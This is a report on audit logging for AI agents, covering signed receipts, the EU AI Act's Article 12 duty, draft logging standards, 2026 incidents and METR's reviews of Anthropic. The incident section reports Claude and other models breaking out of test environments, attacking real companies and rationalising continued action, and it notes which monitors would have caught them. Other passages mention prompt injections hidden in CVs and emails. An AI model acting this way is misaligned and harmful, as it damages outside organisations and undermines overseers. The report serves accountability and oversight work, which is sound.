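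When an AI agent requests a refund, the payment company is an obvious candidate to sign a record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that outsiders help to verify. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the payment company's signature. Both sides of the refund would then have a record, just as both parties must report many financial trades. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, not including sending it to a public log.

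Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses in Sello. An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts. A service can collude with the agent's operator. The public log can also return some genuine receipts and withhold others, since proving that a receipt is in the log doesn't prove that the log has returned all of them.

Two-sided records are also better at finding missing approvals than missing refusals. If the shop pays a refund and has no record of any check, the payment company's ledger reveals the gap. If the gate blocks a refund and nobody records it, the payment company never receives a request, so the two sides' records agree and neither shows the refusal. To count the gate's refusals, an auditor would need a record of the agent's attempts, for instance from the company that hosts the model. Dai and colleagues found that one model provider's stored copies of 708 calls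 matched their own record exactly, so such evidence can exist.

Human approvals also need a record kept outside the agent. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat interface has logged a user's confirmation, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy requires one, so the email broke the policy even if the user did click to confirm. For the shop, a manager's approval would be much stronger evidence if a separate server recorded it with the customer and the amount.

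A disagreement between two records may not show the auditor who was responsible. In the same case, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the agent's log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues don't attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record identifies the sender.

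Independence is also a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that when two agents built on the same model confirm each other, they amount to one opinion. It proposes that auditors publish a grade for the independence of the organisation, the underlying technology and the evidence. A recorder that the shop runs on its own servers would get a low grade for organisational independence, even if it worked well.

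### Adoption

Few companies appear to use these proposals. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the software could add to but not change, and the other 13 had nothing similar. Abak describes AIREP as experimental and claims no outside adoption, and Solozobov reports no deployments. Sharif thanks unnamed developers for production code based on the draft's first version, but gives no numbers. Figuera put Sello's adoption at zero in May 2026.

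Figuera compares Sello with seven other projects and drafts for signed agent receipts, some of which already have working products, and concludes that none has the receiving service sign. That seems unfair to Signet, since Figuera describes its tool server as signing responses with its own key. AIREP, the Agent Audit Trail and the Decision Event Schema all use the same published rules for arranging a record before computing its fingerprint, because two programs that order the fields differently would get different results. But AIREP and the Agent Audit Trail use different signature methods and compute their fingerprints over different parts of the record, so a program that checks one can't check the other.

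Figuera sees little reason for services such as payment companies to sign receipts for other people's agents before regulators require it. The service would take on work and possible liability for someone else's benefit, whereas a company that signs its own records can at least show them to customers.

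## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the standards written for it

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require logs from some AI systems, but not in any particular format. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The logging duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Standards bodies are writing two standards to help companies comply, and neither draft appears to require a common format.

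### Who must keep logs, and for how long

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and monitoring it in use. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and then markets it, does the monitoring after release. The deployer, which uses the system, monitors its operation.

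Article 12 therefore requires the capability to generate logs. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, such as data-protection law, sets a different one. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes the six-month minimum for deployers. Article 21 lets an authority request access to the logs that a provider controls.

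The phrase "under its control" matters when a system contains several companies' software. If the provider hosts the system, the deployer may hold few logs or none. Vendor A may also keep records about its filter on its own servers, where neither the provider nor the deployer controls them. Article 25(4) partly deals with this by requiring a provider to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made it possible to fine companies for breaching this rule.

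Such an agreement could require Vendor A to hand over every score, threshold and filter version. It could also be much vaguer, since the Act doesn't list what information a provider needs from a filter. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The exemption matters less for an engine like OPA, because a provider that runs OPA itself already has the decision log.

### Four fields for biometric systems

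The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, for example cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Article 12(3), which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces in full, requires these systems to record at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
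- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An investigator of a wrongful arrest could use the records required by this list to find out which watchlist the police had used and who had confirmed the match. The records are less helpful if the system failed to recognise someone, because the list requires the input data only for matches. The list also omits the similarity score, the threshold and the software version. It specifies what to record but not the field names or formats, so two biometric systems could record the same four facts differently.

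The Act lists no required log fields for other high-risk systems. It also has no schema or set of permitted verdicts, and it doesn't require logs to record a check's verdict separately from what the system then did. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. It advises providers to work this out from their own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

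Article 12 does not mention tampering, signatures or hash chains, though some writers on AI logging read it as requiring tamper-resistant logs. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. This might cover an intruder who deletes logs to hide an attack, but it barely addresses a company that edits its own logs. A vendor that sells a hash chain as an explicit requirement of Article 12 is overstating the law, though a hash chain may still be a sensible way to protect the logs.

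### The same agent in two jobs

The refund agent is probably outside the duty. Under the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two main ways. Annex III lists uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

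Annex III does not list answering a shop's customers or paying refunds. Vendor B's gate is a safety check in the everyday sense, but it isn't part of a product that Annex I covers. The shop could therefore delete every verdict on the day of the $4,800 refund without breaching Article 12, although tax and accounting law would presumably require it to keep a record of the payment.

Suppose the shop buys a second agent to rank job applications, built on the same model and with the same vendors' checks. The logging duty would apply to this agent because Annex III covers recruitment. A CV might contain hidden instructions to rank the applicant first, much as the email contained hidden instructions to send money. The provider would have to consider logging the attack on the hiring agent but not the one on the refund agent, even though Vendor A's filter performs the same check in both.

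This follows from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can lose a job through no fault of their own, whereas the shop mostly loses its own money. But the duty therefore depends on what a system is for rather than what it can do, so an agent that can spend money, send email or delete files may need no logs under Article 12 if nobody sells it for a high-risk use.

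### When the duty starts

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on July 8, 2026. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
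| Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Zhao and colleagues therefore give the correct date for Annex III, while Sharif gives an outdated one. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to standards and national authorities not being ready on time.

Many systems will also be exempt from the duty after these dates, because it doesn't apply to a system already on the market when the rules start unless the system's design changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, other units of the same type and model share the exemption. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale without logs that meet Article 12. But agents change quickly, and a provider that replaced the underlying model might lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

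The amending regulation did not change Articles 12, 19 or 26, but some of its other changes affect logs. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 19, for those products. Medical devices, for example, could end up with different logging rules from hiring agents.

The regulation also removed the Commission's power to set a binding template for a provider's monitoring plan, with the stated aim of giving providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The binding template would have covered the plan and not individual log entries, but its removal suggests little support for compulsory formats.

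A revised Article 77, however, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documentation in a "machine-readable format" through the market regulator. A machine-readable file is one that a program can process, so each provider could comply while using its own field names. An equality authority investigating ten hiring agents might still need a separate set of instructions for processing each agent's file.

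### Two standards for one article

Providers can choose how to comply with Article 12. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, though, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Most providers will probably want that presumption, so the standards could have introduced the common fields that the Act lacks.

*AI system logging*, an early proposal that the British standards body BSI posted for comment, describes a standard based on the November 2022 draft of the Act. The standard would have defined the structure and meaning of log formats, "including machine-readable schemas", and the proposal suggested adding an open-source library. AI auditors had told the proposers that they had trouble with the definitions of metrics and with how companies passed on technical information. Commission observers thought that live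 transmission of logs might be unnecessary and that a "blackbox", from which investigators retrieve data when they need it, might be enough.

The later drafts are less ambitious and divide the work between two standards. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and covers AI systems anywhere. The second draft, prEN 18229-1, comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, and applies that general material to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid developing the same standard twice. ISO supplies the technical specification. The European standard adds an annex that links its clauses to the Act, and this annex allows for the presumption of conformity.

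| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems in general | mainly organisations that market AI systems or put them into service |
| Main contents | what triggers a log entry, what to record, storage and access | how traceable a system must be, which events to log for the AI Act, biometric systems |
| Data format | an optional example | no clause devoted to one |
| Stage in mid-2026 | final draft | public enquiry |
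| Price of the draft in Germany | from €105.20 | from €90.50 |

The last row is awkward for a small company or an outside researcher. The free previews of both drafts include the opening clauses, but the clauses on what information to record are in the part that DIN, Germany's standards body, sells (DIN, 2025). The free contents list for the European draft shows that a table summarising the events to log is also in the paid part (DIN, 2026).

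Neither standard appears to have been finished by late 2026. Voting on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed in February, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). Smith reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by early June. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 opened on May 28, more than 15 months after its due date, and was due to end on July 27, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development in July. Catalogue entries for the two drafts show publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the duty starts for hiring agents.

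The European standard could arrive sooner because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets AI Act standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. An auditor who asked for a fixed list of verdicts during the enquiry might therefore have to wait for the second edition. By then, providers would have built their logs around the first.

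### Choosing events from a risk assessment

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. A provider has to consider risk when it decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to record. The appliedAI Institute turns this into a procedure. For the hiring agent it might work like this:

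1. The provider describes the system's purpose, which is to rank applications for a recruiter.
2. It identifies situations that could cause harm, such as a CV with hidden instructions that pushes better applicants down the list.
3. It decides how to recognise the situation, for instance by an injection score of 0.70 or more.
4. It decides what to log for that risk and weighs the benefit of each new event against the cost.
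5. It builds the log and arranges for the right people to see it.

The draft standard lists suggested triggers for a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, declining model performance and human interventions. Several of these would cover a safety check's verdict. For example, Vendor A's filter could log a potential attack, and a recruiter's decision to overrule the agent would count as a human intervention.

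This procedure works best for risks that someone foresaw. If a CV with hidden instructions scored 0.62, it would fall below the provider's threshold in step 3, and the filter might record nothing. By contrast, even Solozobov's lightweight records would contain the "allow". According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should help with later attacks but can't supply the missing records of earlier ones.

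The procedure also depends on an unfinished standard. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) refers providers to a separate standard on AI risk management, which was still under development in July, according to Luxembourg's list. The draft also relies on a quality management standard, which has already been published.

The European draft's definition of an "event" is useful for safety checks because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A payment that a gate stopped would fit this definition, so a provider could treat a refusal as an event in its own right. This is close to what slovingu8688-beep asked OpenTelemetry for. The provider would still have to decide whether the refusal was relevant enough to log.

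For the purposes of Article 12, "traceability" means being able to verify from the logs that the system operated in line with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than an incident investigator's. For example, a log might show that the approved version of the hiring agent ranked job applications all day, as intended, without showing whether the filter objected to a particular CV.

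The European draft may also require some providers to keep logs for longer than six months. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, they have to keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This could matter a lot for a hiring agent, since an applicant might learn only a year later that the agent had wrongly rejected a whole group of people. But the longer period applies only if the provider itself judges the harm to be irreversible, and a provider could argue that a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere.

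### Could one tool read two providers' logs?

Suppose two providers sell hiring agents, and both follow the drafts. The international draft lists five possible components of a log entry: a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity and the data itself. When a filter detects hidden instructions in a CV but is in monitor-only mode, the two products might record this:

```
             PROVIDER X                   PROVIDER Y
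timestamp    2028-03-12T09:14:02Z         2028-03-12T10:14:02+01:00
source       cv-filter                    component 14
event code   user_request_outcome         E-207
severity     2                            medium
data         {"injection": 0.81,          "Possible manipulation,
              "result": "deny"}            application passed on"
```

Both entries have all five components. A tool could tell that the timestamps refer to the same moment, because both follow the international date format that the draft recommends. It could not tell whether a severity of 2 is worse than "medium", or that "E-207" concerns an attack. Provider X's entry omits that the application went ahead. Provider Y's entry includes this, but in a sentence, and leaves out the score. Neither entry identifies the policy version.

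The draft allows even looser records than these. Log data can be structured, partly structured or unstructured, and the draft's example of a free-form entry is a screenshot. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and most of the provisions that would help a common tool are only recommendations. For example, entries "should" have timestamps and, where technically feasible, should appear in the order the events happened. The draft does require related entries to be linked, but only where this is feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk.

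The draft does contain an information model, which describes the kinds of events in a log and the data that belong to each. DIN's contents list for the international draft (2025) shows a table of event models in Annex A. If two providers adopted this model, a tool could probably read at least part of both logs. But the annex is "informative", so providers can comply with the standard without following it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, calls it a sample data structure that providers can adapt, so two providers could both start from the sample and still produce incompatible logs.

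VDE's summary also suggests that the required information is better suited to recording faults than verdicts. It lists error codes, messages and severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallbacks, and the recovery steps. These details are useful when a filter crashes. But when a gate correctly returns "deny", no error has occurred, so a provider might fit the verdict awkwardly into these fields or leave it out.

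Different formats are the easier problem, because each provider must specify its log data structures in its technical documentation. A regulator could use those specifications to write a translator for each product, as investigators have to do with the vendors' formats today. The Act also requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. This may be good enough for a regulator with a few products to examine.

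Differences in what the providers chose to record are harder to fix. Provider X might log every verdict from its injection filter. Provider Y might decide that a recruiter's review of each ranking controls the risk well enough, and log only the recruiter's decisions. Both could justify their choices in the documentation. If a regulator then asked how many CVs had contained hidden instructions in March, Provider X's log might show 40 and Provider Y's none. Translating the logs would not show whether Provider Y had received no such CVs or had not recorded them.

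So the answer is no, unless the two providers agree on more than the drafts require. The drafts are flexible partly because the same standard has to work for hiring software, medical devices and face recognition, and a field for a safety check's verdict makes little sense in a system without one. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, as the international draft notes. But a standard could let providers choose most of the events they log and still fix the names and values for a few common ones, such as a check that refused an action.

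The Commission has some room to do this itself. It can adopt "common specifications" under the Act when suitable standards are missing, and these carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It must also issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 26. Guidelines could recommend a set of fields but not make them compulsory. The standards bodies have also begun to define shared fields for a related purpose, AI incident reports, in a draft on Luxembourg's list, ISO/IEC 25870.

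### Rules outside the EU

Rules in other countries don't specify the missing fields either. China's provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover AI-generated text, images and audio. They require providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs and to keep related network logs. These duties are closer to what a safety filter does than anything in Article 12, but the provisions don't list the fields to record for each review.

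The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, compared with the EU's minimum of six months. The regulations define this data broadly, to include a system's inputs and outputs, but do not prescribe a format. If the shop were in California, it would have to keep the hiring agent's rankings but could store them in any format.

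South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. Such a document could describe Vendor A's filter in detail without recording any decision the filter made.

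## Incident reports and outside audits of AI systems in 2026

Several AI companies found in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. That year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the safety claims of one of those companies, Anthropic. These cases partly support the argument that incident reports and audits are fragmented without a common record format. Outsiders can't compare the companies' incidents, and each official reporting scheme covers different facts. But a common format would not have made anyone read the logs sooner or given the public the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

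### Four break-ins during tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth.

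In all four incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

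| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | the early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | the earliest of the other three incidents |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | it finds three incidents |
| July 27 | it notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | it publishes the first report |
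| August | it finds the January incident |
| September 9 | it publishes the full assessment |

Anthropic worked mainly from transcripts, which contain each action Claude took through a tool, the output it received and the reasoning it wrote in between. The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents that ran the search missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

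It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic found three of these events in a day once it looked, so incompatible formats had not hidden them. It admits that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

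If the record of each test run had included a standard field for whether the machine could reach the internet, Anthropic could have listed the relevant runs with one query, and the January incident would probably have been on the list. However, the value would have to come from a measurement. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the machines were offline, so a value copied from the setup documents would have contained the same mistake as the prompt.

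Standard fields for verdicts would have helped less, because there were few verdicts to record. Anthropic had run the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it adds to released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The most useful entry would have been a statement that these safeguards were off.

Anthropic later ran several of its checks on the saved transcripts. The cybersecurity classifiers for another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifiers that restrict autonomous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others.

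This resembles rerunning a policy engine on an old input, and it was possible only because Anthropic had kept the full transcripts. The results are still hypothetical, because an old transcript can't show whether the model would have stopped or tried something else after being blocked.

### One set of transcripts, two conclusions

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the test setup was mainly to blame. In September, it concluded that the models had also behaved in misaligned ways, by interpreting evidence to justify carrying on and by pursuing the task recklessly.

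The transcripts of the first three incidents had not changed in the meantime. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

In one of the September experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each tool output from the incident without the surrounding conversation. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

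In another experiment, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from points partway through. At one of these points, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When a line of output explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route.

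These experiments suggest that the model's stated belief did not control its behaviour, but they don't establish what it believed. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the model's training. The company used language models to classify many of the results and could not check all the labels by hand. It has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

Even with a perfect log, an outside investigator could not have repeated the experiments without the model itself. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR could run the relevant models and read the transcripts. The agreement they later signed runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR interview staff, who may share confidential information. The public can read the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic withheld the others in July to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked.

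*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One is that Anthropic gave Congress the first interpretation, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. An incident form with a single box for the cause would also have recorded the July explanation, so forms need a way to add a later explanation without deleting the first.

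### Incidents at other companies

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their AI models hacked other companies during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because a company with a low total may have safer models or may have searched less. Anthropic's total rose from three to four when it searched more transcripts. To compare the companies, an outsider would need to know how many runs each one examined, how it searched them, and what it counted as one incident. Anthropic counts four runs of Opus 4.7 against the same company as one incident, and another AI company might reasonably report four.

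Even the incidents involving Claude are hard to count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's total of four excludes the case because it happened in another organisation's test, although the model was the same.

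A shared format with shared definitions could reduce these problems. Each report could state the number of runs searched, the model, the organisation running the test, how the model reached the outside system, and which safety checks were active. The OpenAI models exploited a software flaw, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and the UK institute's had permission to be online. These cases call for different repairs, but a reader who sees only "AI model breaks into company during test" can't tell them apart.

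### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes general arguments that its models are safe enough to use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of AI. Some monitors review activity afterwards, while other measures, such as classifiers and restricted environments, can block an action.

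On October 20, METR published a review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They therefore relied on Anthropic's account of the monitoring and did not check it against the monitors' logs.

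Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. The problems with monitoring therefore did not change the rating for July's models, but they would matter much more for a more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

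If Anthropic's monitors had all produced standard decision records, METR could have asked for the total number of actions each monitor examined, flagged, and blocked. It could then have compared the examples with these totals to see how typical the examples were. Anthropic would still have decided whether METR received the records and whether the public saw the totals.

The terms of access have varied a good deal from one METR review to the next:

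| Review | Evidence METR used | What METR reported about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | unredacted report and other materials | the review covers the public version's redactions |
| Pilot with four companies (February to March) | information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted |
| Misalignment risk (October) | internal risk report only | no redactions to the review |
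| Speed-up of AI research (November) | private report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The first two rows come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The last row covers an investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR received much more information for that investigation than in October, but could publish a much smaller share of the important information.

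METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions: to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR for much of the argument, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

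The redactions also make close calls harder for readers to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same investigation, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers would need the evidence that Anthropic removed to form their own opinion on the threshold.

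METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like Open Policy Agent's `masked` and `erased` lists in a log entry, these disclosures show readers that something is missing without revealing the content. Other auditors could easily copy this practice, and a common format could make it routine.

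Some critics doubt that any such arrangement amounts to an audit. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, under which having lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be a conflict of interest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

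The October review came a month after Gyges wrote, and its blunt criticism of the risk report is some evidence that METR doesn't simply endorse what Anthropic tells it. But that criticism doesn't rebut the point about authority, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, which a bank can't do with its regulator's findings.

### Official incident reports

Governments have started to require incident reports from AI companies, but their rules differ. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. It leaves much of the detail to guidance, which the European Commission published in draft in September 2025 with a reporting template. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which they can meet by following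 the EU's voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 has applied to large developers since January 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary common reporting framework for governments and others in 2025.

| Scheme | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover which checks ran and what they decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | national market regulator | the article itself lists no fields |
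| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | partly: failures or circumventions of safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | state Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the urgent cases | no |
| OECD framework | none | whoever adopts the framework | no dedicated field |

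SB 53 requires the least detail. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer may mention its safety checks in the description but doesn't have to.

The code of practice comes closest to covering verdicts. It calls for a root-cause analysis that includes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. This analysis would probably show that a filter had missed an attack. But the developer would have to decide whether it was a safeguard failure when the shop's refund gate returned "deny" in monitor-only mode. Separate fields for the verdict and the enforcement action would remove that doubt.

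The schemes also define incidents differently, which affects the statistics more than the layout of the forms does. Most of SB 53's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic reported no injuries and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, so these probably don't count as incidents under SB 53.

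Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of its model's involvement. If Anthropic's incidents met that definition, the deadline for the first three would have been July 29, because the company found them on July 24. The January incident would have had a deadline in August because the five days start when the developer becomes aware, not when the incident happens. A company that never searches its transcripts could therefore leave incidents undiscovered and have no deadline to report them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it did not commit to the code's reporting schedule.

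Under Article 73, a provider may not alter a system after a serious incident in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule would directly help investigators. It could mean leaving a filter's thresholds unchanged until the authorities have been told, though the provider would also want to stop the harm quickly.

Even complete forms may not be made public. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report, and aviation restricts the use of safety data for a similar reason. However, outside researchers will not be able to compare individual cases.

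### Reading the logs of evaluations

Audits of AI systems often rely on evaluations, in which a model attempts a set of tasks and a grader marks each one pass or fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) argued that these marks are not credible unless somebody also reads the logs. An agent can pass by finding the answer online, fail because of a broken tool, or take a dangerous step and still pass.

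Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark that tests an agent similar to the shop's refund agent. The agent handles an airline's customers and must follow a written policy on refunds and changes. They examined the logs of 13 agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the official answer was inconsistent with the policy, in eight the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

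They measured reliability with pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent completes a task five times out of five. If an agent completed a task in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose five of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose five of the attempts:

$$\text{pass}^5 = \binom{c}{5} \Big/ \binom{n}{5}$$

An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task scores 126/252, or 0.5. The benchmark's result is the average of these scores over all tasks. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the 13 agents' average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

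The method produced some of that rise, because the search for errors started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. The two averages imply that agents scored less than 2% on the tasks removed. But people checked each task by hand after the automated search, and the researchers later discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults. The conclusion that the benchmark was unreliable therefore seems sound, even if "doubled" overstates the agents' improvement.

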